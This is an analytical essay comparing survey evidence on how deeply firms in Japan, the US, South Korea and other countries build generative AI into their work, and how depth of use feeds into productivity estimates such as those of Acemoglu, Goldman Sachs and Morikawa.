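The last column leaves out companies that weren't even considering generative AI, but so few gave that answer that it hardly matters.

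Japan comes last on the headline adoption rate, which includes companies that are only preparing a project. If the rate counts only companies already using generative AI, Japan comes second, ahead of the US. The headline rates span six points, which is too close to rank the countries, because in a sample of 309 people, chance alone can move a rate near 90% by about three points in either direction.

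Process integration varies far more than adoption across the six countries, from 29% to 65%. South Korea has the highest adoption rate but the lowest integration rate, and half of its respondents said employees used AI at their own discretion. US departments are more than twice as likely as South Korean ones to have made AI a formal part of their work, even though the US ranks lower on adoption.

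Other evidence on South Korea is consistent with this. Asia Business Daily's *Samil PwC* reports that over 70% of Korean companies had not moved beyond basic functions such as support and summarising. Samil PwC belongs to the same network of firms as PwC Japan, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

As in the ministry's survey, a department can choose PwC's top answer even if a person checks everything the AI does. The question also covers planned use, so some of the 65% in the US may be reporting plans. PwC also asked about uses of AI that involve autonomous decisions. Of the Japanese respondents most pleased with their results, 25% said their company had or was considering such a use, compared with 6% of those whose results fell short of expectations. Far fewer companies will have a whole process that runs without people.

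The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked a different question about depth of adoption and got a different ranking. In China, 40.9% of firms were using generative AI to pursue transformation or innovation across the whole company, compared with 35.6% in the US, 21.5% in Japan and 20.7% in Germany. Japan and Germany are nearly level on this measure, whereas PwC puts Germany 12 points ahead on integration. Both results could be right, since a German firm may have fixed rules for using AI in each department without a company-wide programme.

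Japanese firms are also unusually divided. In the ministry's survey, 27% had no organised effort to change work with generative AI, compared with less than 5% in each of the other countries. Of the Japanese firms with such an effort, about 33% were working across the whole company, close to the 36% in the United States and above the 22% in Germany. Japan's low average comes more from firms that have left the use of generative AI to individual employees than from firms whose organised efforts are limited.

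PwC has asked its Japanese respondents similar questions since 2023. The share using generative AI or preparing a project rose from 67% in 2024 to 87% in 2026, but the share of those companies whose results were well above expectations rose only from 9% to 10%. This gives little support to the idea that deeper gains soon follow adoption, but it doesn't refute it. New users may be lowering the average while experienced ones improve, and people expect more of AI as the models get better.

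### Results that exceed expectations

Japan Today's *Japan ranks lowest among 6 nations in survey on expectations of AI* gives the share of all respondents to the PwC survey who said results were well above their expectations: 38% in the US, 32% in the UK, 18% in China, 17% in Germany, 11% in South Korea and 9% in Japan. Among companies using AI or preparing a project, the share ranges from 42% in the US to 10% in Japan. South Korea's share in this group is 12%, too close to Japan's for the difference to mean much.

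Like Gartner's figure on productivity goals, this compares results with each company's own hopes, so it is a poor measure of how much AI achieves. Nearly 90% of the Japanese firms using AI in Teikoku Databank's survey had seen benefits such as greater efficiency, according to Kyodo News. But in a separate survey of 139 Japanese chief executives, PwC Japan (2026) found that only about 20% said AI had contributed to sales.

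Japanese managers might simply have expected too much, but the PwC Japan survey suggests otherwise. It asked how large an effect companies were hoping for on working hours, costs and sales. Japanese respondents tended to hope for smaller effects than those elsewhere, and more of them had no particular figure in mind. A low target should be easier to beat. (They may have lowered their targets after a disappointing start, since PwC asked about hopes and results at the same time.)

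Japanese respondents were also less likely to expect quick results, with about 41% thinking AI would show an effect within a year, compared with 66% in the US. In Japan, 64% of users said results were at least as good as expected, compared with 90% in the US. Some Japanese users may have answered before they had anything to judge, as 14% said they couldn't yet evaluate the results, while almost no Americans did. Excluding those who couldn't yet say raises the Japanese figure to about 74% and narrows the gap from 26 points to about 16.

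### Pessimism in Japan, optimism in America

People in different countries also use answer scales differently. If Japanese respondents avoid the strongest option, few will say results were "well above" expectations, however good they were. Combining that answer with "as expected" reduces the American lead from about 4:1 to 1.4:1, so reluctance to choose the top answer could explain a large part of the headline gap.

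When asked what threat generative AI posed, 20% of Japanese respondents chose the most drastic option, that their business might lose its reason to exist, the highest share in any of the six countries. These answers look more like pessimism about AI than a dislike of extremes. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* describes the same attitude among the public, based on Ipsos polling of more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries. Pessimists may rate the same results lower than others would, but worse results could also have caused the pessimism.

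The American answers may be just as unreliable. Among US companies using AI or preparing a project, 75% said they had passed on gains from AI to employees or customers, for example through higher pay or lower prices, compared with 40% in Japan. The US figure is hard to reconcile with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which few executives reported any effect on productivity. PwC's respondents all helped to introduce generative AI at large companies, so they have a reason to think well of it. Part of the gap between the two countries may therefore come from American managers overstating their results, and a Japanese company that used the US figures as a target could be aiming for gains that few firms have made.

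### Firm size, industry and actual practice

Differences in firm size and industry don't seem to explain much. PwC surveyed only large organisations, and when it split the answers by number of employees, sales and industry, it found the same pattern within each group. Some of those groups must have been small, since the 309 South Korean respondents would average about 21 per industry across the 15 industries that PwC lists for Japan.

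The larger Japanese sample allows another check. The share of Japanese users whose results were at least as good as expected ranged from 48% in utilities to 76% in healthcare. Even if every company in the sample had been in healthcare, Japan would have been well short of the American 90%, so the mix of industries can't account for the whole difference.

Japan also trails on questions about what companies have installed, where the answers depend less on respondents' mood. PwC found that 19% of Japanese companies were using or considering three or more AI models, compared with 72% in the US. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications asked whether firms had trained generative AI on their own data or built a database that it could consult. In Japan 24.5% had, compared with 54.4% in Germany, 57.2% in the US and 73.0% in China. This work matters for depth because an insurer's model, for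 example, can't compare the damage in a kitchen with the customer's policy unless it can read the policy. Until it can, an adjuster has to make the comparison or paste in the text.

PwC's figures also make it possible to estimate roughly how much of the gap in results between Japan and the US goes with process integration. The calculation covers companies that were using generative AI, preparing a project or considering it:

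| | Japan | US |
|---|---|---|
| AI formally part of the department's processes | 30% | 65% |
| Results well above expectations, where AI is formally part of the process | 25% | 49% |
| Results well above expectations, elsewhere | 2.5% | 19% |
| Results well above expectations, overall | 9% | 38% |

If Japan had as many integrated departments as the US but kept its own success rates, 17% of its respondents would report results well above expectations. That is 8 points more than now and would close part of the 29-point gap between the two countries. If the US had Japan's level of integration, its figure would fall by about 11 points. Integration is therefore associated with between a quarter and just over a third of the gap.

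Most of the gap remains among departments that gave the same answer about integration. American departments may have gone further in ways that the question doesn't capture, such as passing on the output without checking it. American managers may also judge their results more generously. The rest of the gap is associated with integration but may not be caused by it, because managers who are enthusiastic about AI are likely to choose the top answer to both questions.

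Japan's large companies appear to build AI into their work less than American ones, since two surveys with different questions and respondents both found this. The size of the gap is uncertain, and the surveys differ on whether Japan is behind Germany. The evidence here doesn't show that Japan is behind South Korea.

Statistical agencies could compare countries more reliably by asking a random sample of firms from each country's business register how many supplier invoices they processed without any employee touching them. They could also measure differences in response style by giving every manager the same short description of a firm to rate. For example, the description might say that an insurer's software proposes each payment amount and an adjuster approves it. If American managers call that process "fully automated" and Japanese managers call it "partly automated", the difference comes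 from how they answer surveys, and researchers can allow for it when comparing what managers say about their own companies.

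## From depth of use to national productivity estimates

Even a reliable ranking of countries by depth of use wouldn't show how much productivity each gains from AI. Economists who estimate that gain mostly use the same short calculation, yet their ten-year figures for the United States run from less than 1% to about 20%. They disagree mainly about how much work AI will do and how much it will save on that work, and both depend on depth.

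### The standard calculation

Suppose an economy spends $100 on making a basket of goods and services, and $5 of that pays for work in which firms use AI. If AI makes that work 20% cheaper, after counting what the AI costs, the basket costs $99. The economy can make about 1% more with the same labour and capital, so TFP rises by about 1%.

In general, if AI affects a share *S* of all costs and cuts them by an average fraction *C*, total cost falls by *S* × *C* and TFP rises by 1/(1 − *S* × *C*) − 1. The insurance claim example used the same formula for the fall, with minutes in place of costs. When *S* × *C* is small, the rise in TFP is almost exactly *S* × *C*. This approximation gives 24% instead of 32% for the drafting tool, but for a gain of 1% it is off by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

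Real economies also adjust, as prices shift and workers change jobs. Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten, lets economists ignore these adjustments if the improvement is small and the economy is competitive and already uses its resources efficiently. That last condition fits badly with the evidence on redesign, since Ford's accounts department wasn't efficient before its redesign, and neither were the start-ups before they studied how other companies used AI. The theorem leaves out whatever a firm gains when adopting AI leads it to fix a badly run process.

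### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low estimate is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, put the US gain in TFP at no more than 0.66% over ten years. Misch, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe*, set out the inputs, which multiply as follows:

| Factor | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work, weighted by wages, that AI could do or speed up | 19.9% | 19.9% |
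| Share of that work on which AI is worth its cost | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour costs on the work where firms use AI | 27% | 1.24% |
| Labour's share of total costs | 53% | 0.66% |

An earlier version of the paper estimated 0.71%. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that allowing for tasks that are hard for AI to learn lowered the estimate to about 0.55%.

The 23% is a share of work, whereas surveys report adoption as a share of firms or workers. If someone confused the two and replaced the 23% with the 78% of the American workforce whose employers use some form of AI, Acemoglu's estimate would rise from 0.66% to 2.2%, even though nobody had found more work for AI to do. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated the cost of specialised systems that firms pay to build. Misch and colleagues note that the same study puts the figure at around 80% if the cost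 of AI falls fast enough. That change alone would raise Acemoglu's estimate to about 2.3%.

The 27% comes from early experiments in which people did their usual tasks with an AI tool, so it measures augmentation. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such studies and found gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials, 15 to 30% in field experiments, and generally less when firms introduced AI without an experiment. For an adjuster using a chatbot, 27% is probably too high. It is far too low for a cracked-screen claim that no adjuster handles, because the labour saving is then close to 100%.

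### Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year

The best-known high forecast is older, dating from March 2023. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) estimated for the bank Goldman Sachs that generative AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. Other economists usually cite it as Briggs and Kodnani, after the two who wrote the analysis.

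The forecasters judged that AI could do a quarter of current US work. They assumed that it would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work, which make up 7% of employment, and that these workers would then find slightly less productive jobs. Another 63% of workers would keep their jobs and become more productive. The forecasters based the size of that improvement on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI. Most of these studies found gains of 2 to 3 percentage points a year, but the firms may have been improving faster than others even without AI.

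Acemoglu forecasts a ten-year total for TFP, while Goldman Sachs forecasts an annual rate for labour productivity, which adds up to about 16% over ten years. Without its last row, Acemoglu's table gives a rough estimate for labour productivity. Firms would need 1.24% less labour for the same output, so output per hour would rise by about 1.25%. The ten-year Goldman Sachs figure is still almost 13 times as large.

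Changing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows what it would take to get from his figure to the bank's:

| Assumption | Calculation | Labour saved | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% × 23% × 27% | 1.2% | 1.25% |
| AI can do a quarter of all work | 25% × 23% × 27% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Firms use it for all of that work | 25% × 100% × 27% | 6.8% | 7.2% |
| It saves 55% of the labour there | 25% × 100% × 55% | 13.8% | 16% |

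The 55% is the saving needed to reproduce Hatzius and colleagues' total, which they calculated differently. But the comparison shows that the two sides largely agree about what AI can do. Most of the gap comes from how much of the possible work they expect firms to give to AI, and much of the rest from how much labour they expect firms to save on that work.

The high forecast also doesn't depend on AI replacing whole jobs. Hatzius and colleagues calculated that the boost would still be 1.2 percentage points a year if AI displaced nobody. How quickly the gains arrive matters more. Spreading them over twenty years would halve the annual boost, and spreading them over thirty would cut it to a third. If AI could handle only much easier tasks than the forecast assumes, such as skimming a short article for the main point, the boost would be 0.3 points. If AI could handle tasks as hard as analysing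 the cost of medical care across all US hospitals, the boost would be 2.9 points.

Their ten-year period has no set start date and begins only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. They based this on the electric motor and the personal computer, whose productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of US businesses had the technology. Goldman Sachs later gave dates in *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, which forecasts a measurable effect from that year and an addition of 0.4 percentage points to annual US growth by 2034.

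### Estimates with newer models

Both forecasts predate agents that can work alone for hours. According to an updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that these agents had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that firms were still slow to adopt AI in production. In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers?*, he expected AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years, close to the 4.6% he originally calculated.

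*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the same formula to newer experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and estimates a gain of about 20% over ten years. It assumes that models will keep improving at a predictable rate, so it replaces Acemoglu's 27% with an average productivity boost of 175%.

That estimate looks much too high for the formula behind it. Multiplying 19.9% of work by 175% and by labour's share of costs already gives 18 to 20%, so the calculation appears to assume that firms use AI for all the work it could help with, rather than for Acemoglu's 23% of it. It also appears to treat a 175% increase in output per hour as a 175% cost saving, but costs can't fall by more than 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for each piece of work. With a 64% saving, the formula gives about 7%, and including the 23% lowers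 that to 1.6%. Better models could still raise all of these inputs, and cheaper ones would make AI worthwhile for more of the work.

### What the US statistics show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, reports that US output per hour outside farming grew at an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, and has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

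AI can't explain most of the 0.8-point acceleration, which is about half of what Goldman Sachs forecast. The period begins three years before the launch of ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, and its 2.3% growth rate is only slightly above the average since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the past year, but it also barely grew between 2007 and 2019, so the fall is weak evidence that AI mainly helps with office work. The figures cover only labour productivity, so they don't separate the effect of better methods from that of additional equipment, such as the data centres that AI companies are building.

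The statistics are also too imprecise to show whether there is an effect of a tenth of a point a year, though an effect of 1.5 points a year, sustained for several years, would be hard to miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for the third quarter, a month earlier, was 3.6%. The revision raised the level of productivity by about 0.3%, which is more than the gain that Acemoglu's inputs imply over two years. In March 2026 the Bureau also lowered its count of hours worked for six quarters in a row, which raised productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 without any change in output.

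### Two countries with different depths of use

The standard formula applies one average saving to all use of AI. To compare countries, it helps to separate shallow use from deep use. In country A, firms that produce 90% of output use AI, and a tenth of that use is deep. In country B, only half of the economy uses AI, but two-fifths of that use is deep. If shallow use raises productivity by 1% where it occurs and deep use raises it by 8%, the country with less AI gains more:

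| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy with shallow use | 81% | 30% |
| Share of the economy with deep use | 9% | 20% |
| Gain from shallow use | 0.81% | 0.30% |
| Gain from deep use | 0.72% | 1.60% |
| Total gain | 1.5% | 1.9% |

The result depends on the ratio between the two yields. A's shallow use covers 51 points more of its economy than B's does, and B's deep use covers 11 points more than A's. B therefore comes out ahead only if deep use yields more than 51/11, or about 4.6, times as much as shallow use:

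| Shallow use yields | Deep use yields | A gains | B gains | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 1.08% | 0.90% | A |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.22% | 1.22% | Neither |
| 1% | 8% | 1.53% | 1.90% | B |
| 2% | 8% | 2.34% | 2.20% | A |

The yield from deep use has to include the projects that fail. If half of B's redesigned firms gain 8% and the other half gain nothing, the average is 4%, and A is ahead by 1.17% to 1.10%. This is plausible, given how many reengineering projects went wrong in the 1990s.

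No study has measured the ratio. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that most research on firms records only whether they use AI or how much they invest in it, and that these measures can't show whether each additional bit of use brings a larger or smaller gain than the one before. A government that knew its country's adoption rate and depth of use exactly would still not know whether to encourage more firms to start using AI or existing users to use it more deeply.

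### Japan's 0.2 points and Europe's 1.1%

Masayuki Morikawa of the research institute RIETI estimated the effect for Japan from what workers said about their own use of AI. In *How Much Does AI Raise Productivity?* (2026), he reports that just over 20% of workers used AI in their jobs. For each user, he multiplied the share of tasks done with AI by the improvement in efficiency on those tasks, and got an average gain of 6%. Across all workers, including those who don't use AI, he estimated that labour productivity was a little over 1% higher than it would have been without AI.

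Morikawa expects AI to raise that level by about 0.3% a year over the next several years, as more workers start using it and existing users learn. AI was already adding to growth, so this is only about 0.1 percentage points more than before. He adds another 0.1 points for faster research and development, for a total of 0.2 points a year. Japan's productivity is growing by less than 0.5% a year, so even that would be a noticeable improvement. Morikawa calls the estimate a mechanical calculation with considerable uncertainty.

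So far, most of the growth in his figures has come from more workers using AI. *Macroeconomic Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity* (2024), an earlier survey, reported that 8.3% of workers used AI and that it had raised national productivity by 0.5 to 0.6%. Dividing the productivity gain by the share of workers using AI gives a gain of 6 or 7% per user, about the same as now. The number of users has more than doubled since then. New users gain less, so experienced users may have improved while new users held down the average.

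Multiplying average use by average savings can understate the average gain. Morikawa's *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2026) covers Japan's machinery industry, where AI users did 12% of their tasks with it and were 20% more efficient at them, on average. Multiplying those averages gives 2.4%, but the average gain he reports is 4%. Both can be right if people who use AI for more of their work also gain more on each task. For example, one worker might use it for 2% of her tasks and save 5% on them, while a colleague uses it for 22% and saves 35%. Their averages are 12% and 20%, but their average gain is 3.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the colleague. Acemoglu's calculation also multiplies averages, so it would understate the national gain if AI saves most where firms use it most.

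Misch and colleagues applied Acemoglu's formula to 31 European countries. Their preferred estimate is a 1.1% rise in TFP over five years. They kept his figure for labour savings but changed the other inputs. In past data, wages were the main influence on how widely European industries adopted AI, since replacing an hour of work saves more where the hour costs more. European wages are lower than American ones, so they assumed that AI would be worthwhile for 18% of the work it could do, rather than 23%, and let that share vary with wages across countries and industries.

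Their total is higher than Acemoglu's mainly because they assume that AI can help with more work. If 18% of that work is worth giving to AI and costs there fall by 15%, a gain of 1.1% implies that AI can help with roughly 40% of all work, twice his figure. (The true number is probably lower, because the countries and industries with the highest wages also tend to have the most suitable work.)

Industry mix also affects a country's gain. Luxembourg, with high wages and a large financial sector, gains about 2%, more than four times as much as Romania. Across 44 combinations of assumptions, Norway's gain ranges from almost nothing to 5.1%. Misch and colleagues also estimate that Europe would lose more than 30% of the gain if licensing rules, privacy laws and the EU's AI Act halved what AI could do in the work those rules cover.

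Morikawa's projection relies on workers' plans and on learning, and does not use wages in this way. Industry mix affects his estimate mostly through research, because Japanese manufacturers, especially machinery makers, use AI heavily in R&D.

Spread over five years, the European figure of 1.1% is about 0.2 percentage points a year, the same as Morikawa's. The match is a coincidence, because his figure is an increase in labour productivity growth, half of it from research, while the European figure is AI's whole contribution to TFP and includes no research effect. Neither estimate separates firms that add AI to existing work from firms that redesign the work. If Japan's large companies do build AI into their processes less than American ones, Morikawa's figures would reflect this only through workers' answers about their own tasks. They would therefore exclude, for example, any claims that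 an insurer settled without an adjuster.

### The productivity J-curve

National statistics can also misstate the gain from redesign. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a major new technology first makes productivity look lower than it is, and later higher. To use the technology well, firms have to train staff, clean up data and work out new processes. This work has lasting value, but statisticians mostly don't record it as investment.

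An insurer with 100 employees shows how the error arises. Each employee produces one unit of output a year. For two years, five of them stop settling claims and redesign the process instead. From the third year, the same 100 people produce 110 units:

| | Output in the statistics | Redesign work | Measured productivity | Productivity with redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
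| Years 1 and 2 | 95 | 5 a year | 95 | 100 |
| From year 3 | 110 | 0 | 110 | 107 |

In the first two years, the statistics include the hours of the five redesigners but not what they made, so measured productivity falls by 5%. From the third year, the insurer uses an asset that took ten units of work to build. If wear and the return investors expect add up to 30% of that amount a year, the asset adds three units of input annually. Output has risen by 10%, but total input has also risen from 100 to 103, so the true improvement is about 7%. Because the statistics omit the asset, they attribute the whole 10% to productivity.

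The three economists estimated the effect for earlier technologies, using stock-market values to infer how much unrecorded investment accompanied each dollar of recorded capital. With that investment included, US TFP at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than in official figures, mostly because of software. The method relies on share prices reflecting the value of unrecorded investment, but a high share price can also reflect weak competition or excessive optimism among investors.

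In the J-curve, the firm's true productivity never falls, and part of the later boom is an accounting error. With the thresholds in AI chains, by contrast, the gain itself arrives late.

The J-curve, a common explanation for AI's small visible effect, is hard to reconcile with the evidence that most use is shallow. Buying chatbot licences takes little redesign, so it should cause hardly any dip in measured productivity. If only a small minority of firms are rebuilding processes, there can't be enough unrecorded investment to hide a large national gain. Firms with shallow use do spend some staff time on training and experiments, but measured US productivity shows no sign of a dip and is growing faster than before the pandemic.

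### From shallow use to future gains

The view that the gap promises a boom combines several claims:

> Many firms use AI, but most use it only shallowly. The large gains come from deep use and redesign. Firms that use AI shallowly today will deepen their use, so large gains lie ahead.

People who make this argument often leave out the claim that firms will deepen their use, though the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

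**Many firms use AI.** The evidence for this is weakest when use is measured by task, because most users do only a small part of their work with AI. But the breadth of adoption matters here only as a sign that firms have the tools and some experience with them. Even the Census Bureau's adoption rate, the lowest of the US estimates, is rising.

**Most use is shallow.** Surveys could be missing a lot of automation, but that would weaken the optimists' case more than the sceptics', because most executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on productivity. If their firms already use AI deeply without anyone noticing, then deep use doesn't raise productivity, and the gains expected from it are not still to come.

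Firms that use AI more deeply may have been better firms to begin with, so their gains may not come from depth of use. The start-up experiment largely addresses this concern, because founders were assigned at random to study reorganised companies, but it covered only young firms. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* also notes that Acemoglu expects firms to automate the easiest tasks first, in which case each further step into harder work brings smaller gains. However, the thresholds in AI chains mean that returns needn't shrink steadily.

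Countries where most firms make only shallow use of AI may have the most to gain from deeper use, but probably less than the results of current deep users suggest. If country A's firms raised their share of deep use from a tenth to two-fifths, and the newcomers gained the same 8% as existing deep users, the country's gain would rise from 1.5% to 3.4%. But the firms that went deep first probably had the most suitable work. If the newcomers gained 3% instead, the country's gain would reach only 2.1%. Other firms may have good reason to keep a person checking every case, and so may not move to deep use.

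AI is getting cheaper and more reliable, which can make full automation worthwhile for firms that now have good reason to stop short of it. Firms will therefore probably use AI more deeply, at least for routine processes, but the pace is much less clear, and the same change took decades with the electric motor.

**The gains ahead are large.** Even if all the other claims are true, moving from shallow to deep use raises productivity only once. An insurer that halves the labour in a claim can't repeat that saving every year. Misch, Park and colleagues' *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend* (2025) likewise describes the 1.1% as a one-off effect of adoption. Lasting growth would have to come from new industries and faster research, and the paper cites an estimate that these could let AI add 1 percentage point to annual US labour productivity growth. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises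 Acemoglu for dismissing this possibility with almost no analysis, and argues that even a modest shift towards computing in research could double productivity growth.

This is a serious objection to the low forecasts, but it doesn't support the argument from shallow use. A laboratory can discover a drug with AI whether or not insurers reorganise their claims departments. Large national gains could therefore arrive while most firms' use stays shallow, and the gap between adoption and automation would not have predicted them.

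### What would count against the argument

If productivity gains depend on firms redesigning their work, weak productivity figures can be read as a sign that firms haven't done so yet, and strong ones as a sign that they have started. This argument is useful as a forecast only if some possible result would count as evidence against it.

The claim that gains come from depth of use would be doubtful if, by 2029, output per hour had grown no faster at firms that redesigned their processes around AI in 2026 than at similar firms that got the same tools but kept their old processes. Three years should be long enough for most of the J-curve's early dip to pass. The comparison would have to include firms that abandoned their redesigns.

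The claim that shallow users go deeper is easier to test. Statisticians could follow firms that first used AI in 2025 and count the cases each firm completes using AI without human help. If that number had hardly changed by 2029, even as AI became cheaper and better, shallow use would look lasting rather than temporary.

Goldman Sachs forecasts a productivity boom that begins once about half of businesses use generative AI. Whether they have reached that threshold depends on the measure. In the Atlanta Fed's survey, firms employing 54% of the workforce already used language models in November 2025, so the boom should be under way. But in the Census Bureau's data, only a quarter of businesses use any AI, so the boom may be years off. Unless the forecast is tied to one measure, anyone can postpone testing it indefinitely by switching measures.

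Fixing the measure in advance would prevent that. A fair test might begin when the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate, which was 32% last winter, passes 50%. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies that productivity would then grow by about 3% a year. If growth averaged less than 2% over the following five years without a deep recession, the forecast would have failed. Acemoglu's forecast would be consistent with that result, but it would be in doubt if growth stayed near 3% for a decade and the industries that had automated most accounted for the increase.
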